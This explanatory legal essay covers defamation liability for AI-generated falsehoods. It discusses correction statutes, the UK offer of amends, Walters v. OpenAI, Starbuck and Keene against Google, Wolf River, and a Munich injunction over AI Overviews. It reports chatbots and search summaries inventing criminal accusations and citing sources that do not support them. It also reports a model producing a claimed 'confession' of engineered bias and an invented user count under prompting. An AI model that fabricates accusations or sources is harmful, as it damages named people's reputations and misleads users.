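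Section 581 of the Restatement covers distributors, such as bookshops and newsstands, which pass on what others have written. They are liable only if they know or have reason to know that an item is defamatory, and a specific complaint can give them that knowledge. The Volokh Conspiracy post argues that AI companies should be at least as responsible as a bookshop because they built the program that writes the words. A product that quotes a retrieved page looks more like a distributor, but in the United States section 230 may protect its operator even after notice.

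English law is stricter about repetition in principle, since anyone who repeats a libel is as responsible as its author, but judges have struggled to apply it to automated systems. In a 2009 case discussed in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024), a training company sued over Google search snippets that linked its name with the word "scam". The judge held that Google was not a publisher even after notice, partly because no human had reviewed the snippets and partly because Google had no simple way to stop the words from returning. OpenAI could say the same about a model. But the Court of Appeal later held that Google could become a publisher after notice when it hosted other people's blogs, and an Australian court rejected the 2009 reasoning because search engines work as their owners intend. Binns and Edwards therefore consider the 2009 decision a doubtful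 precedent for language models. A Canadian court followed it in 2015, however, so Google may well cite it against MacIsaac.

### What a correction earns

American courts have generally refused to recognise a duty to publish a retraction. Many states instead reduce the damages a publisher might have to pay if it makes a prompt correction. The deadlines range from 48 hours or the next issue in Ohio to 30 days in Texas. Examples of these laws include California's *Civil Code section 48a* and a model statute completed in 1993 by the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states to adopt. North Dakota's version of the model statute is the *Uniform Correction or Clarification of Defamation Act*.

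| | California, section 48a | Uniform Act in North Dakota |
|---|---|---|
| Publications covered | News publications that appear at least weekly, in print or online, and broadcasts | All publications, including electronic transmissions |
| Time to request a correction | 20 days after learning of the statement | 90 days after learning of the statement |
| Time to publish it | Three weeks after the demand | 45 days after the request, or 25 days after receiving evidence that the publisher asked for, whichever is later |
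| Required form | About as conspicuous as the original, in the same outlet | Refers to the statement, goes to the complainant and is likely to reach substantially the same audience |
| Damages after a correction | Proven financial loss | Proven financial loss |
| Damages without one | Also harm to reputation and feelings, and punitive damages on proof of ill will | Whatever defamation law otherwise allows |

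Complainants who miss the first deadline can recover only financial loss, even if the publisher corrects nothing. North Dakota is stricter and allows a lawsuit only if the complainant has requested a correction or the publisher has made one, though serving a complaint that contains the necessary details counts as a request. California's statute uses "actual malice" in an older sense, meaning hatred or ill will towards the plaintiff.

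Section 48a almost certainly doesn't cover a chatbot. The California Legislature (2015) extended it to weekly and online publications to give them the same protection as daily newspapers, but it still covers only publications that contain news and appear at least once a week. The Uniform Act is broad enough to cover a chatbot's answers. If MacIsaac had sued under it and Google had corrected the summary properly and on time, he could have recovered the fee for his cancelled concert and for any other bookings he could prove he had lost, but nothing for being called a sex offender. Hood has described no lost income, so he might have recovered nothing.

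Publishers hesitate to correct a story because the correction can be used at trial to prove the story was false, as the Star Tribune explained. The Act addresses this by keeping a correction out of evidence except to reduce damages. A similar rule would ease the worry that a developer creates evidence against itself by working on its model's errors. Under the Act, a publisher can also offer a correction after the deadline, at any time before trial, if it pays the complainant's legal costs up to that point. A complainant who refuses the offer can then recover little beyond financial loss and those costs.

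Someone quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press called the model law "pretty darn favorable to the press", but by 2013 only North Dakota had enacted it, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Analysis HB 1406*. Washington then passed its own version, the *Uniform Correction or Clarification of Defamation Act* (2013), which gives publishers 30 days to publish a correction. Wherever the publisher still has the statement online, the correction must appear with it and be equally prominent. The Florida Senate's *CS for SB 752* (2025), a committee version of a bill, would have limited damages only if the publisher removed the statement from its website.

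None of these laws forces a publisher to correct anything. A discount on damages matters only to a publisher that expects to owe them. If the surgeon in the earlier example is a public figure and can't prove actual malice, the newspaper loses nothing by ignoring her. Similarly, a developer that had never heard of a falsehood before the notice would lose nothing on its earlier answers by ignoring it. Only liability for later answers would give it a reason to act, which is why the single-publication question matters.

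### The British offer of amends

Sections 2 to 4 of the UK Parliament's *Defamation Act 1996* require more of the publisher in exchange for more protection. A publisher that wants to settle can make a written offer of amends before it serves its defence. The offer must include a suitable correction, a sufficient apology, reasonable steps to publish both, and compensation and costs.

If the complainant accepts the offer, the lawsuit ends, but he can still enforce the offer's terms. If the two sides can't agree on the wording of the correction and apology, the publisher may read its own version in open court with the judge's approval. If they can't agree on the money, a judge sets the amount on the same principles as defamation damages, and can raise it if the correction was poor or the apology grudging. A good correction only reduces compensation for harm to reputation under this procedure,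 whereas it eliminates that compensation under the American statutes.

If the complainant refuses the offer, the offer becomes a defence, but a publisher that relies on it can't use any other. The defence fails if the publisher knew or had reason to believe that the statement referred to the complainant and was both false and defamatory. The law presumes that the publisher didn't, so the complainant has to prove that it did. A dated notice with good evidence would do much to prove this for any answers the model gave afterwards. An AI company would therefore do best to make its offer early and stop the model from repeating the falsehood at the same time.

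The offer is still voluntary, but section 9 of the Act lets a judge order a correction and apology when the defendant has no realistic defence. If the parties can't agree on the text, the judge can make the defendant publish a summary of the judgment.

### Who learns of the correction

Under all three statutes, a publisher gets little or no legal benefit from fixing an error silently. North Dakota requires a correction to refer to the statement it corrects, so neither of OpenAI's changes after Hood's complaint would count. The Washington legislature gave a reason for such a rule when it wrote that a correction may restore a reputation more quickly and thoroughly than winning a lawsuit. A correction can do that only if people who believed the original statement see it.

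Some people who read the original story will miss a printed correction in the next issue, and others will first learn of the accusation from the correction. Still, the Uniform Act treats a later issue of the same newspaper as likely to reach substantially the same audience. If no later issue will appear in time, the publisher must use another medium with an equivalent audience or, if the parties cannot agree on one, the region's largest newspaper. The publisher must also take reasonable steps to correct copies it has not yet distributed, which is roughly what a developer does when it repairs a model.

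An AI company could meet the rest of the test by writing to the accounts that received the falsehood, if it has the records, or by publishing a correction where people who rely on its answers are likely to look. The organisers who cancelled MacIsaac's concert might have seen such a notice. Even if they had searched for him again, an amended summary with no mention of the earlier mistake would have left them to work out which version to believe.

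## American lawsuits: Walters, Starbuck and Keene

In Walters, the earliest American defamation case over an AI answer, nobody had told OpenAI about the falsehood before its model generated it. OpenAI won in May 2025. Two later plaintiffs, Robby Starbuck and James Keene, say they complained to Google repeatedly and that its products kept producing false accusations against them. In 2026, courts in Delaware and Illinois let their claims proceed, but neither court has decided whether Google did anything wrong.

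### One answer to a sceptical reader

Mark Walters, who hosts a radio show about gun rights, sued OpenAI over a May 2023 ChatGPT conversation. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from a Washington think tank, describes the conversation. Frederick Riehl, the editor of the website AmmoLand, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against Washington state's attorney general. He pasted parts of the group's complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the whole document, and ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. Riehl tried the link twice more, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary in which the complaint accused Walters of embezzling the group's money.

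The lawsuit was really about whether the attorney general had harassed the group over its politics. When Riehl asked for news reports on the supposed embezzlement, ChatGPT told him that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the lawsuit began. He also had a copy of the complaint and a press release about it, according to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. Within an hour and a half, he knew the accusation was false.

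Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025. After both sides had gathered evidence, she found nothing that a jury needed to resolve and decided the case without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, counts three independent grounds for the decision: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as stating actual facts, Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault, and he had suffered no damage.

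The first ground depended heavily on what Riehl knew. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link. OpenAI's terms told users that answers might be inaccurate, and Riehl had received invented answers before. Cason concluded that a reasonable user with that experience would not have believed the accusation without checking it. Someone who simply asked ChatGPT who Mark Walters was would have had far less reason to doubt the answer. Goldman, a law professor, points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if disclaimers alone can defeat a claim, nobody has much reason to bring this kind of lawsuit again. The order didn't need to hold that disclaimers alone are enough, because Riehl also had the warning about the link and his own experience of invented answers.

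### Care in general and care after a complaint

Cason began the fault analysis with negligence. The test in Georgia is whether a publisher acted as a reasonable publisher of ordinary skill and experience would have in the same position. Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done to prevent errors, or of how OpenAI had fallen short. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing false outputs, and Walters did not rebut that testimony.

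Walters argued instead that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make mistakes. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for every mistake its language model made, however careful the company was.

Her reply answers that argument convincingly, but it would not defeat a complaint about one known error. Someone who had sent OpenAI proof of a particular falsehood could accept that all models make mistakes and argue only that a careful company would have dealt with this one. A developer could meet that standard by investigating and making a reasonable attempt to fix the error, even if the fix was imperfect.

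Cason's comparison with the rest of the industry would also apply differently once someone has reported a false output. Goldman objects that OpenAI largely sets the industry's standard and so will tend to meet it, while smaller companies may not. If most developers handled complaints badly, a company could lead the industry and still leave a damaging falsehood in place for months.

Walters would have lost even if he had proved negligence. Cason held that Walters was a public figure, at least on the subject of gun rights, because he says his show attracts 1.2 million people every 15 minutes. He therefore had to prove actual malice. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI "had any way of knowing" that the answer Riehl received would probably be false, according to the order as quoted by AEI. Knowing that ChatGPT made mistakes in general was not enough.

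The better reading of the order is that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors supported its defence because nothing suggested that it knew about this answer. Goldman reads the order as implying that such efforts rule out actual malice. That would be a poor rule for a company that has received a notice, because a developer can spend heavily on accuracy across millions of conversations and still knowingly let its model repeat one accusation about one person. Cason had no such facts before her.

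The last ground was damages. Walters admitted in his deposition that he had suffered no harm and was not seeking compensation. That left punitive damages, which Georgia law allows only if the plaintiff has first asked for a correction or retraction, and Walters had not asked for either.

Walters would have lost even if he had requested a retraction. He would still have lacked a statement of fact, evidence of fault and any harm, and he would have had to prove actual malice to get punitive damages. A letter sent after Riehl's chat would have mattered only if ChatGPT had later produced the same false claim for somebody else.

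AEI welcomes the ruling because it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to check what a chatbot tells them. These incentives are useful, but none concerns complaints about false outputs. A developer reading only this order would learn to write clear disclaimers and hire a good expert. After the ruling, Walters's lawyer said he and his client were considering their options, the ABA Journal reported.

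### Starbuck's posts and letters

Robby Starbuck, the activist whose complaints Senator Blackburn raised at the Senate hearing in October 2025, had sued Google in Delaware a week earlier. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss his claim in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had moved to dismiss before either side had to produce evidence, so Adams had to assume that Starbuck's factual allegations were true. The events below are therefore Starbuck's version.

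In December 2023, Starbuck learned that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution if asked. On 13 December he posted about this on X, tagging Google's accounts, its chief executive and one of its chief scientists, and asked for a retraction and a correction. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and the two exchanged emails. Google merged Bard into the newer Gemini on 8 February 2024. Starbuck posted again on 22 February and tagged a senior director in Google's AI divisions, who then followed his account. Two days later, the employee who had emailed him wrote that she had tried to help him without success and had just resigned.

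Starbuck gives few dates for the next seventeen months. He then sent letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and both reached Google's legal department. He is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI products generated after those letters, and Google does not argue that any of them is true. The first five date from 14 August, two days after the second letter, and the last from 17 October.

On the day Starbuck sued, a Google spokesman said the issues mostly concerned Bard hallucinations that Google had "addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. That may describe how the dispute began, but all 22 statements date from 2025, and Starbuck says a Google employee was still trying and failing to help him in February 2024.

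Some of the 22 statements closely repeat one another. On four occasions between 15 and 27 August, Google's AI falsely linked Starbuck to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Nine statements contain invented accusations of sexual misconduct, with varying accusers and details. A story that he shot a man in the leg appears only once. The list can't show a recurrence rate because Starbuck doesn't say how many queries produced no falsehood.

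Because the false stories varied, what Google could have learned from the letters depends on which stories they described. If they described the Capitol story, Google had a complaint about a specific falsehood that its AI then repeated four times. A letter of 12 August could not have warned Google about the shooting story of 17 October unless the AI had already produced that story. Otherwise, the letter could at most have shown that the system kept falsely accusing Starbuck of crimes. That knowledge is more specific than knowing that models make mistakes, but less specific than actual malice usually requires. If courts required separate notice of each new accusation, it would be harder to hold anyone responsible for a model that varied its false accusations than for one that repeated them.

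### Who at Google has to know

Both sides accept, for this motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. When the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must also show that that state of mind can be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. Adams took this rule from *Page v. Oath*, a 2022 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court. Suppose a newspaper reports that a mayor took a bribe on a day when he was in hospital. The paper's receptionist knows he was there because she visited him, but the reporter and editor don't. The newspaper has not acted with actual malice, because the receptionist wasn't responsible for publishing the story.

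The responsible people are easy to identify at a newspaper, but at an AI company they might be the engineers who train the model, the staff who manage its filters, or whoever decides which complaints deserve attention. The rule would be impossible to satisfy if courts required an employee who knew what a particular answer would contain, and meaningless if they accepted the knowledge of anyone who opened the mail. A sensible rule would require that people with the authority to act on the falsehood knew about it.

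Adams did not have to define that group. She described one course of events that Starbuck might be able to prove, in which the letters identified the same 22 statements and reached the people who police the AI's outputs, and those people could have corrected the problem but took no action and let the statements continue to reach users. If discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, supports this account, it would be evidence of actual malice.

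Google argued that Starbuck's letters had gone to its lawyers, not its engineers. Adams found no binding authority that required Starbuck to write directly to the people responsible, and almost no case law on how the rule applies to AI. She noted that creating and managing AI products is a team effort, and declined at this stage to assume that the legal department played no part in policing what the AI publishes.

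That seems right as a starting point, because an outsider can't know which team controls a chatbot's answers. If a letter to the legal department didn't count, a company could protect itself by keeping its complaints staff away from its engineers. But Starbuck still has to establish who read the letters, where those people sent them, and what they believed. A lawyer who read a letter and honestly concluded that Starbuck was lying would not have known that the statements were false.

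What the notice says therefore matters. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI invented the sources for its claims, and an employee can check within minutes whether a cited news article exists. If a letter pointed out that a cited article does not exist, the employee who read it would find it much harder to claim that they honestly believed the accusation. Refusing to check could itself become evidence against Google.

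Adams also suggested that invented sources can by themselves support a finding of actual malice, since courts have drawn that conclusion about other publishers. This reasoning suits a reporter, who knows when he has made up a source, better than a language model, which can invent an article without any Google employee knowing. The invented sources seem more useful as evidence of how easily Google could have confirmed Starbuck's complaint after receiving it.

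The posts on X are weaker evidence than the letters because they concerned Bard, and Starbuck isn't suing over Bard's statements. Adams declined to disregard the posts, partly because Google had merged Bard into Gemini and the products might share what she called "a defamatory design". But two products can share a name and a website while running on different model weights. If the posts help Starbuck, it is probably by showing how Google handled an earlier complaint.

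### How the court distinguished *Walters*

Google relied heavily on Cason's ruling, but Adams gave several reasons for not following it. The most important was that Cason ruled after discovery, when she had evidence of what Riehl had seen and an expert whom nobody had contradicted. Adams had only the allegations in Starbuck's complaint.

Walters's case relied on OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT could invent facts, whereas Starbuck says he told Google about the problem before the 22 statements appeared and that Google did nothing. He also alleges that Google deliberately built its AI to defame him.

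Starbuck's evidence for deliberate design comes from two of the AI's own answers. In one, it apparently "admitted", when prompted, to an engineered bias against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. The other stated that it had given false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could not call its AI a habitual liar and then ask the court to believe these two answers, and suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the first. Adams declined to rule out either answer without evidence. She considered it possible that the AI tracks its users and understands its own design.

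Both answers are probably false outputs too. A language model has no built-in access to other users' conversations or to its developers' motives, and it can make up an exact number as easily as a criminal conviction. Google's server records could provide a real figure if the company kept them. The supposed confession adds little to Starbuck's case, and his letters support it much better.

The two courts also disagreed about whether the reader must have believed the statement. As Google presented *Walters*, the Georgia court asked both whether a reasonable reader would have been misled and whether the actual reader believed the statement. In Delaware, a plaintiff needs to show only that a third party would understand the statement as defamatory. Riehl's doubts would therefore not have been decisive there, although the warnings he had seen could still have mattered.

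### Google's other objections

Google complained that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements or in what circumstances. The prompts could matter a great deal, because an accusation that appears in reply to a neutral question about Starbuck's career is more damaging to Google than one a user got by asking for the worst possible story about him. Adams thought that demanding this detail now would force plaintiffs to carry out discovery before it had begun. Two people had asked Starbuck in person about the AI's claims. He will have to identify them later, which his lawyer conceded could be difficult. He alleges that his children and colleagues also received false statements.

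The parties had a similar dispute over what the letters said. Starbuck hadn't attached them to his complaint or described them precisely, so Adams didn't know which falsehoods they mentioned, if any. Google argued that his case should fail for this reason. Adams observed that Google hadn't produced the letters either and was asking her to assume the worst about them. A future complainant could avoid this dispute by listing each false statement in the letter and attaching a copy to the complaint.

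Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding authority that required Starbuck to do so at this stage. The objection has some force for later stages, because inaction shows less about a company's state of mind if it could have done nothing useful. But Google, unlike Starbuck, knows its own systems. OpenAI had shown by 2024 that a company can block a name outright, so Google would need to explain why it couldn't do that or something narrower, at least while it looked for a better fix.

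On damages, Google relied on the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives. Courts there do not presume that a defamatory statement caused harm. Adams found that they do accept emotional distress as an injury, and that Starbuck had described specific fears of an attack on himself or his family. His claim could therefore survive under the law of either state. Google did not invoke Section 230 in this motion. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer, discussing the case, say it does not protect AI-generated content.

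None of these allegations has been proved. In Delaware, a claim survives a motion to dismiss if recovery is "reasonably conceivable", which Adams described as a test of what is possible, not what is probable. Volokh and Bambauer also discuss Delaware's unusually permissive rules on this point. Google agreed to assume, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams didn't decide that question. Claims Journal (2026) reported that she had put off the case's novel questions. Discovery was still to come when she ruled on 24 July 2026.

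### Keene and the recurring life sentence

James Keene's claim rests on fewer statements, which Google allegedly told him were errors. Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he then agreed to gather evidence for the FBI inside prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Hall was convicted, and Keene's conviction came off his record. Keene later wrote a memoir, which became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

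Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), which quotes the judge's ruling at length, reports an allegation that a 2025 search for "Jimmy Keene net worth" produced AI Overviews saying he was serving a life sentence. They cited a Wikipedia page that did not say so. Keene was an informant, and a plausible explanation is that the system attached his name to details about the man he informed on. If so, the error was a faulty summary of true pages, like the one that harmed MacIsaac.

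Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026 that adds later statements. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small website that follows such lawsuits, gives the details. The following sequence of allegations comes from that article and the ruling.

| Date | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 24 to 30 May 2025 | AI Overviews state that Keene is serving life without parole, and then that he murdered three women |
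| 27 and 31 May 2025 | Keene complains to Google twice |
| 27 June 2025 | An AI Overview states that he is serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina, and he later complains again |
| 15 June 2026 | An AI Overview repeats the statement about Butner |
| 8 July 2026 | An AI Overview calls him a successful "drug/gun dealer" |
| 27 September 2026 | An AI Overview calls him a former drug-dealing "kingpin" |
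| 28 September 2026 | An AI Overview states that his 1996 sentence was for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy |

Keene says that Google apologised privately after each of his three complaints in 2025 and blamed an unknown error by its AI. If he can prove this, he will have an advantage over Starbuck, because that would show that somebody at Google accepted that the statements were false. It would still not settle who was responsible, because a support worker may have written the apologies without telling anyone who could change the AI Overviews. Calling the error "unknown" also suggests that Google had not found the cause, whether because it investigated and failed or because it never investigated.

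The statement of 15 June 2026 seems to be the most important one on the list. It repeats a claim that Keene had complained about almost a year earlier. By then Google had been defending this lawsuit for about nine months, since it moved from an Illinois state court to federal court in September 2025, so Google could hardly argue that its legal department had overlooked the complaint. It could still argue that it had tried a repair which later failed, or that claims of a life sentence had become rare. Google's own records of tests and changes would be the best evidence for either argument.

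The other statements from 2026 help Keene less. He says that he never sold guns or faced a weapons charge, so the statements about weapons may well be false and damaging. But Google couldn't have learned from a complaint about a life sentence that its system would later invent a weapons conviction. Google may also argue that "kingpin" only exaggerates, since Keene did plead guilty to a drug conspiracy. In September, the judge rejected the part of his original claim based on the statement that he had a drug trafficking conviction.

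According to Bot Mutiny, Keene counts as a limited public figure and must prove actual malice. He argues that Google's failure to take reasonable steps over seventeen months shows actual malice. Such a failure ordinarily describes negligence, so he will need to connect it to someone who knew that the statements were false or had serious doubts about them. His best evidence for that is the repetition of the statements after an apology. It is unclear how much he wants, since the amended complaint asks for at least $2.5 million in one place and what looks like $250 million in another. As of 15 October 2026, Google had not responded to the amended complaint in the court record that Bot Mutiny reviewed.

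### Warnings on a search page

On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in northern Illinois let the main part of Keene's original claim proceed. He applied a stricter test than Delaware's, because federal courts require a claim to be plausible. Much of his ruling concerned the argument that had worked for OpenAI, that users would not treat an AI's answer as fact.

In a January brief, Google argued that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews conveyed facts, given the disclaimers that went with them, as the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). Google says that every AI Overview carries a warning that it "may include mistakes", but Keene's lawyers said that no such warning appeared when they ran test searches. Durkin left this factual dispute for a later stage and analysed the statements as if users had seen no disclaimer. Adams had taken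 much the same approach in Delaware, where she refused to rely on warnings without knowing what they said or which users had seen them.

Durkin also explained why a search differs from Riehl's chat. Riehl deliberately asked a chatbot to produce a summary and received repeated signs that something was wrong. But someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants a fact, and Google describes search as a way to connect people with "relevant and reliable information". An ordinary user may not think of the paragraph at the top of the page as a chatbot's work.

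Google next argued that users could click on the linked Wikipedia article and discover the error. Durkin thought the link made matters worse, because a citation suggests that the summary reports what the source contains and so gives readers a reason not to look further. This is a persuasive account of how people treat citations. It also means that adding links won't necessarily protect a company unless its system checks that the linked pages support what it has written.

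None of the three rulings establishes a general rule about disclaimers. *Walters* shows that disclaimers can help defeat a claim when the evidence concerns one unusually well-informed reader. *Starbuck* and *Keene* show that a company can't rely on disclaimers before there is evidence about what readers saw. If Google proves that a clear warning accompanied every AI Overview about Keene, it may still succeed on this point. A warning in small type below a confidently worded paragraph about three murders would presumably count for less.

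Once a company has been notified of a specific error, a general warning that some answers contain mistakes becomes a weaker excuse, because users can't tell from it which answers are wrong. After Google had apologised to Keene, it allegedly knew that a particular statement about him was wrong, while the people searching for him did not. Google's argument in Delaware that disclaimers count against an inference of malice has the same problem, because a company can sincerely warn the public about errors in general while knowing that a specific accusation is false.

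### Wolf River and the lower standard

Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company that sued Google in March 2025, may not have to prove that anyone at Google knew the claims about it were false. Its losses are also more concrete than those in the other cases. Late in 2024, its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit over deceptive sales practices with the state's attorney general, who had never sued it.

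Google tried to move the case from state court to federal court. On 9 January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that it had asked too late, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) explained. Wolf River had served its complaint on 14 March 2025 with a letter in which it put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The letter gave Google enough information to know that the case qualified for federal court, so the time limit started to run then. The judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts without addressing whether Google was at fault.

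The fault standard could decide the outcome. Wolf River will probably need to prove only negligence, but if Google can show that Wolf River is a public figure for this purpose, Wolf River will have to prove a responsible employee's state of mind, like Starbuck and Keene.

Under a negligence standard, Wolf River would avoid the "brought home" problem, but it would need the evidence that Walters lacked. It would have to show what a careful company in Google's position does to prevent a search summary from inventing a government lawsuit, perhaps through an expert on how such systems check their sources. Wolf River could make a simpler case about any false answers that continued after March 2025, because Google by then had a formal complaint, a figure for the losses and a claim that it could check against public court records. A jury could decide whether a reasonable company would have acted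 on that information without having to decide how well language models should work in general.

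## The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A German publisher with a complaint much like Wolf River's won a court order against Google less than four months after first writing to it. On 28 May 2026, three judges at Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) ordered Google to stop repeating in its AI Overviews that the publisher and its subsidiary ran scams. The order is a preliminary injunction, which is provisional and can be granted quickly on limited evidence. The companies sought no damages. German courts can order a company to stop harming someone's reputation even if nobody there was at fault, so the companies did not have to show what anyone at Google knew.

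### From the first search to the judgment

The publisher sells its books and magazines through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. Google's autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam", to searches for the shop's name. On 20 January, the AI Overview for that search began with "yes". It described the shop as known for dubious business practices, linked it to two unrelated companies and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about other businesses, never mentioned the publisher. Google's system had apparently merged separate companies, much as it merged MacIsaac with another man.

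| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | The first false summary appears |
| 26 January | A differently worded summary repeats the accusation and adds bills for phone calls that never took place |
| 2 February | The publishers' lawyer sends a letter and an email. Google replies that it can't process complaints sent to that email address and points to an online form, which the publishers then use |
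| 10 February | The same search produces a summary that is similar in its main points |
| 24 February | Google asks for more information |
| Some time after 10 February | A new summary warns readers not to confuse the shop with a dubious company |
| 23 April | The court hears the case |
| 28 May | The court grants most of what the publishers asked for |

The falsehood reappeared eight days after the complaint, and Google took another two weeks to ask about it. The judges counted both the email and the form as notice, although Google had said it could not process the email.

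The order lists eight statements that Google may not make about the publisher and seven about the subsidiary. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000.

### Direct and indirect infringers

The parties disagreed most about whether Google was a direct or an indirect infringer. A direct infringer causes the harm by its own conduct, while an indirect infringer contributes to harm that someone else causes and has the legal power to prevent it. The person who wrote on the Californian tavern's wall would be a direct infringer, and the owners would be indirect ones. A German court can order either to stop, but an indirect infringer is liable only if it has breached a duty to check, and that duty normally begins when it receives a notice.

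Both sides cited two rulings by the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court. In the more recent one, BGH (2018), two people sued Google over links to forum pages that insulted them. The BGH held that the pages were not Google's own content, because other people had written them and Google had only made them easier to find. A search engine has to act only after it receives specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance.

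The BGH's main reason was that people can't make sensible use of the web without search engines. Google also has no dealings with the people who write the pages it lists, so it can't easily investigate a dispute about them. If it were held liable too readily, it would remove lawful pages whenever it was in doubt. However, the rule is not entirely favourable to Google, because the BGH's examples of obvious violations include clear mix-ups of people.

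The BGH's earlier ruling, *Google “Autocomplete”* (2013), helps Google more. In 2010, the founder of a cosmetics and food supplement company found that Google was completing his name with "Scientology" and "fraud". A lower court thought the suggestions meant only that other people had searched for those words or that the words appeared on linked pages. The BGH disagreed, reasoning that users expect a suggested word to have some real connection with the name. Google's program had combined the words, so the BGH treated the suggestions as Google's own content.

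Even so, the BGH made Google liable only if it failed to take reasonable steps after learning of the violation. Writing such software is a legitimate business, and the harmful combinations arose only because of what users had typed, so the court could fault Google only for failing to take precautions. Once someone reported a violation, Google had to prevent similar ones. A German court can therefore treat a statement as a company's own and still make liability depend on notice.

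### Why the summaries counted as Google's own statements

The Munich judges first considered the form of the summaries. Ordinary search results show links and short extracts, but these summaries answered the user's question with a "yes", grouped the supposed tricks under headings and added advice, in a structure that none of the linked pages shared. The judges held Google responsible for the result because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

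They gave more weight to the second reason, that the summaries contained claims that none of the sources made. No linked page connected the publishers with the two other companies or accused them of frequently changing their names.

PPC Land lists a third reason, which the judges gave when explaining why the BGH's rules for search and autocomplete did not fit. The publishers couldn't sue the law firm, because its article wasn't about them. If Google also owed nothing unless a violation was obvious, the publishers might have had nobody to sue over a false statement that took some work to disprove. This is a good argument for requiring Google to investigate complaints properly, but a weaker one for liability before any complaint, since a proper investigation afterwards would mostly solve the problem.

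The second reason would not apply to a summary that accurately repeated a false page. The judges relied on the first reason for some accusations that might have come from customer reviews, such as the claim that the shop ignored written enquiries. They held that Google had adopted these accusations by stating them as fact in new words. A summary that attributed the complaints to a few reviewers would probably have been easier to defend.

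Google replied that the links showed users where the information came from, and that users know they should not blindly trust AI. The judges relied on an established rule of German press law that a newspaper is liable for a false front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headlines. The AI Overview also made sense by itself, and the judges found nothing in it suggesting it might be unreliable. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. In *Keene*, Judge Durkin took a similar view of citations.

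The autocomplete ruling was harder to distinguish. The judges reasoned that autocomplete suggests a question, whereas an AI Overview gives an answer. That difference matters because the BGH had partly blamed other users' searches for the harmful suggestions, and no user had supplied the invented link between the publishers and the two companies. But AI Overviews, like autocomplete, are a legitimate business, and Google did not design them to defame anyone. A higher court could reasonably conclude that the BGH's reasons for requiring notice apply to both products.

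### What Google had to check

The judges did not decide whether Google is liable as soon as a false summary appears, because nobody disputed that Google had received a notice. They accepted that a duty to check might arise only after a notice. This fits poorly with their finding that Google was a direct infringer, since direct infringers are normally liable without notice. An appeal court could apply the autocomplete rule and still uphold the order.

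If no notice is necessary, the publishers could have gone to court on 21 January. They would still have had a good reason to write first, because a claimant in Germany who sues without warning usually has to pay the costs if the defendant concedes immediately. Notice would matter more in a claim for damages, which generally requires fault.

The judges rejected Google's argument that it had to act only on obvious violations. The BGH had set that limit for links because a search engine can't easily investigate other people's pages. Google can check an AI Overview against its source pages without contacting anyone. An employee who opened the law firm's article would have found no mention of the publishers. The BGH's concern that companies would remove too much is also weaker here, because withdrawing a summary leaves the links in place, whereas removing a link hides a whole page from searchers.

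Such a comparison would find a summary that departs from its sources, but not one that accurately repeats a false source. It also depends on retrieval, because a chatbot that answers from its weights has no list of pages to compare with its answer. A court therefore could not call the check easy in the same way for such a chatbot. The argument that there is nobody else to sue would be stronger, however, because no website would have contributed to the answer.

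### Whether the notice showed that the claims were false

Google had a better argument about the quality of the notice. It said it could not know whether the publishers had ties to the two other companies, and that the complaint did not explain why the remaining accusations were untrue or how the summaries affected either publisher. By Google's account, one summary did not name the parent company and mentioned the subsidiary only in brackets.

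A bare denial proves little, because a company that really did trick people into subscriptions would deny it too. If Google withdrew every accusation on request, it would help fraudsters hide warnings from their victims. Google also presented reviews and forum posts in which customers complained about undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and changes of name. Google's request for more information on 24 February was a sensible response to an incomplete complaint, but it would have been more persuasive three weeks earlier.

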